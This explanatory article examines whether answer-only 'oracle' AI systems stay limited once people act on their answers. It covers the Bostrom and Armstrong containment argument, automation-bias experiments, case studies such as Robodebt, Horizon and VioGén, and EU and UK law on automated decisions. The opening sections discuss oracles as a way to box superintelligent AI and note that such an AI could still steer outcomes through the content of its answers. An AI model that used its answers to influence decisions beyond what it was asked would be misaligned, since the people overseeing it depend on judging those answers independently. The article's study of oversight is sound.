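# Oracle AI: whether answer-only systems stay limited when people act on their answers

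## What an answer-only system is and why the limit is expected to hold

An oracle AI, or answer-only system, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose only output is answers to questions. An answer may be a paragraph of text, a probability, a score from one to ten or the name of a treatment. People can act on it or ignore it, and the system does nothing further. Examples include programs that calculate risk scores for judges to read before deciding on bail, programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and chatbots with no access to other software. Organisations that use such systems often say that the system only advises and a person decides. Researchers have set out the argument behind this reassurance most fully for far more capable systems, and it depends on conditions that a given court or clinic may not meet.

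The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle", according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They had in mind a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human ability, and worried that it could direct the future according to flawed goals. Bostrom kept almost the same definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI can meet this definition without great intelligence. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, that narrow oracles already exist, such as the pocket calculator. Bostrom also allowed for oracles that cover a single domain, such as mathematics, and for oracles that return only a yes, a no or a probability. A reoffending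 score is limited in both ways, since it covers one topic and gives one number.

An agent, by contrast, carries out actions itself. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads patients' records and selects a drug. If the system is an oracle, it displays the drug's name, and a doctor who agrees writes the prescription. If it is an agent, it sends the order straight to the pharmacy. Both versions may use the same model and make the same mistakes. If the oracle overlooks an allergy, it harms the patient only when a doctor also overlooks the allergy or trusts the system over the record. If the agent overlooks it, the order goes through and harms the patient unless somebody notices in time to cancel it.

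### The argument and its three conditions

The limit is expected to hold because a system with no means of acting can do harm only through a person, who can refuse to act on its answer. Another advantage of oracles, according to *From Superinelligence*, a set of reader's notes on Bostrom's book, is that they have less need to understand what people intend. This makes sense if a person reads each answer before anything happens.

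What the argument establishes is that a person *can* stop a bad answer. To conclude that bad answers will mostly be stopped, one has to assume three things about the decision-maker, the person with authority to act on the answer:

- The decision-maker can judge the answer independently, using evidence or expertise that does not come from the system.
- The decision-maker does judge it, in the ordinary run of cases and not just when something looks odd.
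- The decision-maker is free to reject it, with the time and the standing to act on a different view.

Whether someone can judge an answer depends heavily on the kind of question. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and the same reader's notes suggest that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for these. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is laborious, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the result. A forecast that a defendant will reoffend has no such check. A judge who releases the defendant may learn later whether the forecast was right, but one who detains the defendant never learns what would have happened on release.

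People can also be formally free to reject an answer but find it hard to do so in practice. A benefits official who must justify in writing every departure from the system's recommendation, and who has a daily target of cases to close, will probably reject recommendations less often than a colleague who has the same formal power but neither burden.

Armstrong and his co-authors saw that restricting a system's effects on the world does not restrict the content of its answers. A rule that the hospital system may only display text does not control which drug it names, how confident the wording sounds or which alternatives it leaves out. They therefore concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A person's ability to refuse also offers no protection when the answer is right but the person's purpose is bad or foolish, because the person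 wants the outcome. Oracles could give great power to whoever operates them, and *Superintelligence* lists limited protection against foolish use among their drawbacks.

### Limited influence and limited harm

Calling a system "limited" can mean that its influence is limited, so that people would have made much the same decisions without it, or that the harm it does is limited, so that outcomes are no worse, or not much worse, than they would otherwise have been. People who defend a system by saying that a person decides usually argue that the harm is limited because the influence is.

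How much a system influences decisions does not determine how much harm it does. If doctors heed nearly every warning from a program that flags dangerous drug combinations, the program steers nearly every decision it touches, and patients are better off if the warnings are good. Doctors might mostly ignore another program, except in rare emergencies when they have no time to think. If that program is badly wrong in those emergencies, it may kill people even though it influences few decisions.

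When people agree with a system's answers at a high rate, they no longer limit its effects, though their agreement does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Good outcomes then depend on good answers, so someone who relies on the system needs evidence about the quality of its answers.

### Automation bias

Of the three conditions, experiments have most directly tested whether people who could check an answer actually do so, and often they don't. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion and discount other information. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before current AI. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was the first study to make that comparison directly, according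 to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a study in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not always accurate.

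The aid then failed in two ways. It did not flag six events, so students could make an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. On six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, so students could make a *commission error*, which means following a wrong answer. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

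The experiment is useful because the students had few other obstacles to checking the aid. The evidence they needed was on the same screen, they knew that evidence was reliable, and nobody penalised them for ignoring the aid. On average they also underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Evidently, doubting a system in general does not lead people to check its individual directives. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, but that analysis included only 39 people, so the correlation is only suggestive.

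We can also use the same data to distinguish influence from harm. Skitka reported average correct responses for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid worked properly, so subtracting one from the other gives the figures for the 12 faulty events.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
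| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Over the whole session, the aided students did better than the unaided ones, although the published abstract reports the reverse. The unaided students clearly did better only on the events that the aid got wrong. The aided students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on faulty ones, so the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on a faulty event is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as one on an ordinary event. The ratio is rough, partly because any button press on the six silent events counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong one. But the same tradeoff applies in a hospital or court, where the cases a system misses may well be the unusual ones in which a mistake does the most harm.

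Skitka's colleagues also tested trained pilots, since students earning course credit may not behave like professionals with lives at stake. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and during the flight a false message announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators that would confirm a fire. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An overseer may likewise give a sincere description of how staff use a system that doesn't match what they do.

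### Why people stop checking

Skitka and her co-authors leaned towards the explanation that people prefer to spend as little mental effort as possible, which makes it tempting to rely on a computer that is usually right. They also pointed to social loafing, the habit of working less hard when others share a task, and to the deference people show to authority. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, emphasised attention. On their account, automation bias overlaps with complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely when it seems to be working well, and both arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the system. People have limited attention and withdraw it from whatever the automation appears to have covered. They may then miss a gauge that contradicts the automation, either because they never look at it or because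 they look but fail to take it in.

Telling people to verify a system's directives may not fix this problem. In a second experiment with the same simulator, Skitka told some participants that they *must* verify every directive, and added the word "Verify" to the directives that half of the participants saw. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. Teaching participants about commission and omission errors reduced only commission errors. These participants followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

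Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, however, because some people see the contrary evidence and still follow the system. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person never consults evidence that was readily available. For example, a doctor with the weak form doesn't open the allergy record, while one with the strong form reads it and assumes the system must know something. Making the record easier to find might help the first doctor but would not help the second, who trusts the system too much.

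Jovchevski and his co-authors also insist that automation bias requires contrary evidence to have been available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction shows the bias if the instruments contradict it, but not if there is no contradicting information. They would also exclude an operator whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. This distinction matters for assigning blame when something goes wrong. If the decision-maker had no independent evidence or no time, the failure lies in how the deployer (the organisation using the system) arranged the work, and calling it a bias wrongly blames the decision-maker.

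### What the evidence looks like now

People showed automation bias with cockpit computers in the 1990s. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The first result fits an explanation based on mental effort and the second fits one based on trust, so both mechanisms seem to be at work.

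Systems that produce text may also affect people in a way that the flight simulator could not capture. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested. A gauge stays accurate whether or not a pilot looks at it, but if a system shifts the views a person would use to judge its answer, the person may check conscientiously and still find nothing to object to. This threatens the ability to judge independently, which the students in the simulator never lost.

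Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, infer that automation bias in general erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. This seems right as a statement of the risk, but the 65% from the simulator can't be assumed to hold in a courtroom. Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that research on modern AI-driven workplaces is still limited. Some people err in the other direction, rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even where it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In that case the system has little influence, and the harm comes from ignoring it.

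## Following an answer to its consequence to see who decides

An investigator can see who decides by following one of the system's answers through the records to its effect on a person. This is better than relying on policy documents or interviews. A policy document shows who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person uses it, and interviews have limits too, as the questionnaire answers of Skitka's pilots showed. Closed cases suit this method best because their logs are complete. The investigator can pick one at random, then repeat the exercise with a case in which the answer proved wrong and one in which nobody responded.

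The trace should start where the system was first used in the case, which may be before the recommendation. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists several possible uses: a system can make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome, guide an official through the facts and law, or automate part of the fact-finding. People easily overlook the last of these, but an official who decides every case personally still relies on the system if it supplied the income figure the decision depends on.

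### Six questions about one answer

1. Who receives the answer? It may go to the decision-maker, to a clerk who passes it on, or straight to the person it concerns.
2. What else do they see? Independent evidence may be on the same screen, in another database or nowhere. Access logs show whether anyone opened it.
3. What happens if they do nothing? The case may wait, lapse in the person's favour or go ahead as the system recommended.
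4. How long do they have? Dividing working time by the number of cases gives a more reliable figure than asking staff.
5. What does an override cost them? The cost can be a form, a supervisor's signature, a missed target or blame if the override turns out badly.
6. Who can reverse the result? It matters who has to start the process, how long it takes, how many people use it and whether the consequence is on hold in the meantime.

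You can often tell who decides by checking whether an answer takes effect when everybody stays silent. If it does, the system and the procedure around it together work as an agent, even though the system outputs only text.

The trace should also include the person being judged. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system and neglects whether the person being judged can understand and question the judgment. Even a careful official may be working from a record that the claimant has never seen and could have quickly corrected.

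### A caseload that rules out checking

Suppose a benefits official has to close 60 cases in a 450-minute working day, and a system recommends an outcome for each. That allows an average of 7.5 minutes per case. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the official can properly read at most 22 of the 60, which leaves ten minutes for the other 38, or about 16 seconds each.

Suppose that three of the day's 60 recommendations are wrong. If the official picks files at random and spots every error in the files they read, they will catch about one of the three on average. If rejecting a recommendation takes another 20 minutes of written reasons, each rejection means one fewer file read. Training the official to be more sceptical would not give them more time to read. They could catch more errors by choosing the right files, but only if they had some way to tell which recommendations are doubtful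 before reading the files.

### Workload: Cigna's claim denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director (a doctor employed by Cigna), who can sign the denial.

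In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the benefits official's 7.5 minutes per case, they would have spent 37,500 hours. One director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, and former employees said directors saw no patient records. Cigna also sent directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

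Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over the denials, its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before signing. In its undated *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically approves 94% of the claims it reviews. It also said that directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that patients have already had the treatment, so a denial affects who pays and not who gets care.

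Those limits on the harm are real, but they do not show that directors exercised independent judgment. Even Cigna's own list of what they reviewed does not include the patient's medical record. The record mattered in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On his first appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

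Few patients appeal. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. PBS reported that customers of US health insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. ProPublica later reported on a different Cigna process, which decides in advance whether to cover a procedure for members of its Medicare Advantage plans. Those patients appealed about one denial in five and won about 80% of their appeals. People may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so we can't use the 80% to estimate how many PxDx denials were wrong. But it does suggest that a low appeal rate is poor evidence that denials are right.

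Cigna argued in court that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised, because they used the software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the court has not found that the doctors took 1.2 seconds. The judge also dismissed part of the case and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the remaining plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*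 (2026), the two sides will argue over that request until March 2027.

### A reversed burden of proof: Robodebt

Cigna at least required a doctor's signature, whereas under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the government could claim a debt because nobody had proved the computer wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. The Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the income the person had reported, the department inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to show otherwise. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

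Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The department would infer A$1,000 of unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights when the person had earned nothing.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers used such mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for pay details. Under the new scheme, recipients had to contradict the figure or have a debt, and potentially a 10% penalty, "automatically raised against them", according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. To contradict it, they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia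 pointed out that the department had the power to obtain these records itself. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the department issued 20,000 debt notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party.

Oversight of the scheme as a whole also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. An external reviewer can reverse a result only if it can get the evidence, from the organisation under review or elsewhere. The department kept using the method until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September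 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Total redress has reached about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts and A$475 million that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay. The attorney-general called that settlement "the just and fair thing to do". Among other changes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind those decisions, and a halt to debt recovery while a person disputes the debt, including while they look for payslips, unless the law expressly allows recovery.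 Services Australia, as the department is now called, says it will implement the recommendations addressed to it.

### A presumption that computers work: Horizon

Robodebt put the burden of proof on recipients through administrative practice. In the UK, a rule of evidence had a similar effect on sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran post office branches. Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999, calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as money the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen. Some of these shortfalls came from software faults. Sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure in Horizon, and they had to accept it before they could move on to the next trading period. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

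Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts returned to presuming that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption in theory, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at trial in 2010 that Horizon might be at fault for a shortfall of about £74,000. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

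The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose known problems with Horizon, and had in effect expected defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. The presumption was therefore not the only cause, since an honest prosecutor would have handed over the evidence needed to rebut it, but it allowed a prosecutor who withheld that evidence to win.

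The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust. Both it and Fujitsu have since apologised. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. The presumption needed separate reform, which the Ministry of Justice began with a call for evidence from January to April 2025. Reform is difficult partly because courts also rely on the presumption for routine evidence such as breathalyser readings, and requiring full proof in every case would be slow and expensive. The ministry therefore asked whether different rules should apply to different kinds of software.

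### An ignored label: facial recognition arrests

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. It can return faces even when the culprit is not in the database, and then every result is an innocent person. Police forces and vendors therefore commonly label a match an investigative lead that does not justify an arrest by itself.

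The document that led Detroit police to Robert Williams carried such a warning, in capital letters. A detective put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same surveillance video. She picked him out, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit's police chief at the time blamed poor detective work, not the software. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

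The second promise addresses a subtler problem. The software selects a person because he resembles the culprit, so a witness who then picks him from a line-up may only be confirming the resemblance. The police seem to have two pieces of evidence, but the second depends on the first. Phone location data or a bank record would be independent evidence.

Police have kept making such arrests. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 US police departments whose records it could examine in detail had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a match and a witness's identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described. The department said it never arrests anyone solely on the basis of facial recognition. In July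 2025 officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps after facial recognition linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged errors in the investigation.

British police made a similar mistake in January 2026. They arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he told the Guardian he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual assessment after the software returned the match. A human did check the software's answer, but only by comparing the same two faces again.

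### Pressure to leave a score unchanged: VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports abuse by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and VioGén returns a risk level that determines how much protection police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases.

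An officer who keeps the score has nothing to explain, while one who raises it has to justify the change and commits colleagues to extra patrols or checks. If a woman whose low score was left unchanged is later attacked, the officer can cite the system's score. This plausibly puts pressure on officers to keep scores, but the 95% figure does not prove it, because officers would also leave scores alone if the scores were good. A later section explains why override rates mislead.

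A low score can have severe consequences. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 women in a judicial review who were killed after VioGén assessed them, the system had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. Those 55 cases show where an officer's independent judgment would have mattered most, but they don't give the system's error rate, because most of the women it assesses are rated at those two levels and very few are killed.

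Spain's Interior Ministry defends the system, saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since VioGén began in 2007, though other policies changed over the same years and may explain part of the fall. In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised version without the lowest risk level, so every woman assessed is now rated at least low risk. The change helps women whom officers would have left at that level, without requiring any officer to disagree with the score.

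### AI and simpler software

Of the five systems, only facial recognition clearly uses modern AI, a model that learns from examples to compare faces. VioGén applies a statistical formula to questionnaire answers. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt divided a year's income by 26. The patients suing Cigna call PxDx an algorithm, while Cigna calls it "simple sorting technology" with no algorithms or AI.

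The mechanism is the same because each organisation's procedure attached a consequence to the output, however the software produced it. If the Department of Human Services had replaced its averaging with a far better AI model, fewer debts would have been false, but a recipient who did not reply would still have owed the money. Better answers reduce the harm without reducing the system's influence. AI can also make checking harder. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show what was wrong with a Robodebt figure, but someone identified by a face-matching model cannot redo its calculation and has to find separate proof that they were somewhere else.

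### Signs that a human decision has become nominal

An investigator can look for the following signs in logs, case files and staff rules. A single sign may have an innocent explanation, since some answers take only seconds to check, but if several appear together, the organisation should stop describing the system as advisory.

- Staff typically approve answers in less time than it takes to open the file, or approve them in batches.
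- The decision-maker's only evidence came from the system, or from someone who had already seen its answer.
- The answer takes effect if nobody responds.
- Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a form, a supervisor or an explanation.
- The written reasons repeat the system's output and mention nothing particular to the case.
- Mistakes come to light through appeals, lawsuits or journalists, and hardly ever through the person who is supposed to check.
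- When asked who decided, each participant names another: the official points to the score, the provider points to the official, and the reviewer points to the original file.

If these signs leave doubt, the investigator can give the decision-maker some closed cases with the system's answer reversed and the rest of the file unchanged. Someone who is really deciding will object to at least some of the reversed answers and can point to the evidence against them.

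## Establishing whether the law treats the answer as a decision

Several laws treat a system more lightly if it only advises, so an organisation that calls its system advisory is often also making a legal claim. The test for that claim differs between laws, so the same score can be advice under one and a decision under another. EU judges have looked at what the recipient does with a score. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, looks mainly at how the provider (the organisation that develops and sells the system) intends people to use the system.

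### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan usually does. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can put their own case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

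An organisation might try to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the system and the person. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An official who approves 50 files at a time without opening them would not meet that standard.

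The SCHUFA case was harder because the system and the employee belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores how likely people are to make their payments and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing business confidentiality. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

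In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The court found that the score met all three conditions in Article 22:

- There was a decision, because the court read that word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- The processing was solely automated. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about them.
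- The effect was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The ruling depends mainly on the finding of significant effect, since the refusal came from the bank and the CJEU attributed its effect to the score. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might not count if lenders gave it little weight.

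The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that this would leave "a lacuna in legal protection" and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. In a separate case about a refused mobile phone contract, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data.

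Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must now comply, not just the lender. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* takes to mean that it applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it scores anyone. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one, but expressed serious doubts.

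### Applying "draws strongly" to a lender

SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers considered scores important but not usually decisive on their own. This could be consistent with the Wiesbaden court's finding, because a score can be decisive only when it is bad. The court noted that a bank might refuse an applicant with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of collateral, but a bad score almost always led to refusal.

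A lender that wants to know whether it draws strongly on a score should calculate how often its decisions match the score separately for low and high scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 have low scores. It refuses 196 of those 200 and 300 of the other 800. Its decisions match the score in 696 cases, or about 70%, which makes it look as if the bank exercises its own judgment, even though it refused 98% of applicants with low scores.

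Even the 98% does not measure how much the score influenced the bank. If staff would have refused 180 of the 196 anyway after looking at income and existing debts, the score changed only 16 outcomes. The CJEU did not require that comparison, so a lender could fall within the ruling even if the score rarely changed its decisions. The ruling may therefore be too broad as a test of influence, but it still helps applicants by letting them demand an explanation from the company that knows how it produced the score.

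The ruling also makes a provider's legal duties depend on customer conduct it may not see. Two banks can buy the same score with the same instructions. One might refuse nearly everybody below a threshold, while the other asks those applicants for payslips and approves a third of them. The provider may then be making automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but not the second's. To find out, it would need its customers to report how often each score leads to a refusal.

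### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU had not amended Article 22 by late October 2026, though a change was under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. At present, somebody can argue that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it. The Commission's wording would have ruled out that argument, making the contract exception easier to use.

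The first compromise text drafted in the Council, where EU governments negotiate, deleted this proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The deletion may not be final, because a later compromise again contained a recital (an explanatory passage) on the right not to be subject to automated processing, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own. Until those talks finish, organisations have to work from the existing article as the CJEU interpreted it.

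### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the question from the provider's side. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and courts. A system for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the provider must intend the system for at least one of four kinds of work:

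- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as unusual grades from one teacher, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

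A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its role, so most systems that score individuals cannot use the exemption. A tool that translates applicants' CVs for a recruiter could qualify for it, because translation is preparatory work, but a tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not, even if the recruiter reads every CV and often ignores the ranking. EU legislators did not accept a human decision-maker as a reason to treat listed profiling systems more lightly.

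The exemption for preparatory work is the hardest to apply. Suppose a tool summarises a benefits claimant's file without assessing the claimant, and the official reads only the summary. If the summary leaves out a letter about the claimant's illness, the official may refuse the claim without knowing the letter existed. The tool should not qualify for the exemption, even though the provider might call its work preparation, because the summary has materially influenced the outcome. The CJEU rejected a similar argument when it refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a mere preparatory act.

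Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and enter the system in an EU database. EU institutions took negotiating positions on registration, among other points, in March 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reported that the resulting amendments passed on 29 June, so a provider should check the registration duty in the amended Act. A deployer can ask for the provider's written reasoning and compare it with what its own staff do.

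### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not specify how much involvement is enough, but ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count.

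The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU, where the question is mostly whether the organisation may make the decision automatically at all. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected about them and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

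The British test applies to each particular decision, so a job description cannot decide whether it is met. The benefits official from the previous section can read 22 of the day's 60 files properly and has about 16 seconds for each of the others. The official has the same training and authority in all 60 cases, but their involvement looks meaningful in the 22 and hard to defend as meaningful in the other 38, unless those take only seconds to check. To offer the safeguards to the right claimants, the agency would have to know which group each claimant was in, so it needs a log of which files the official opened.

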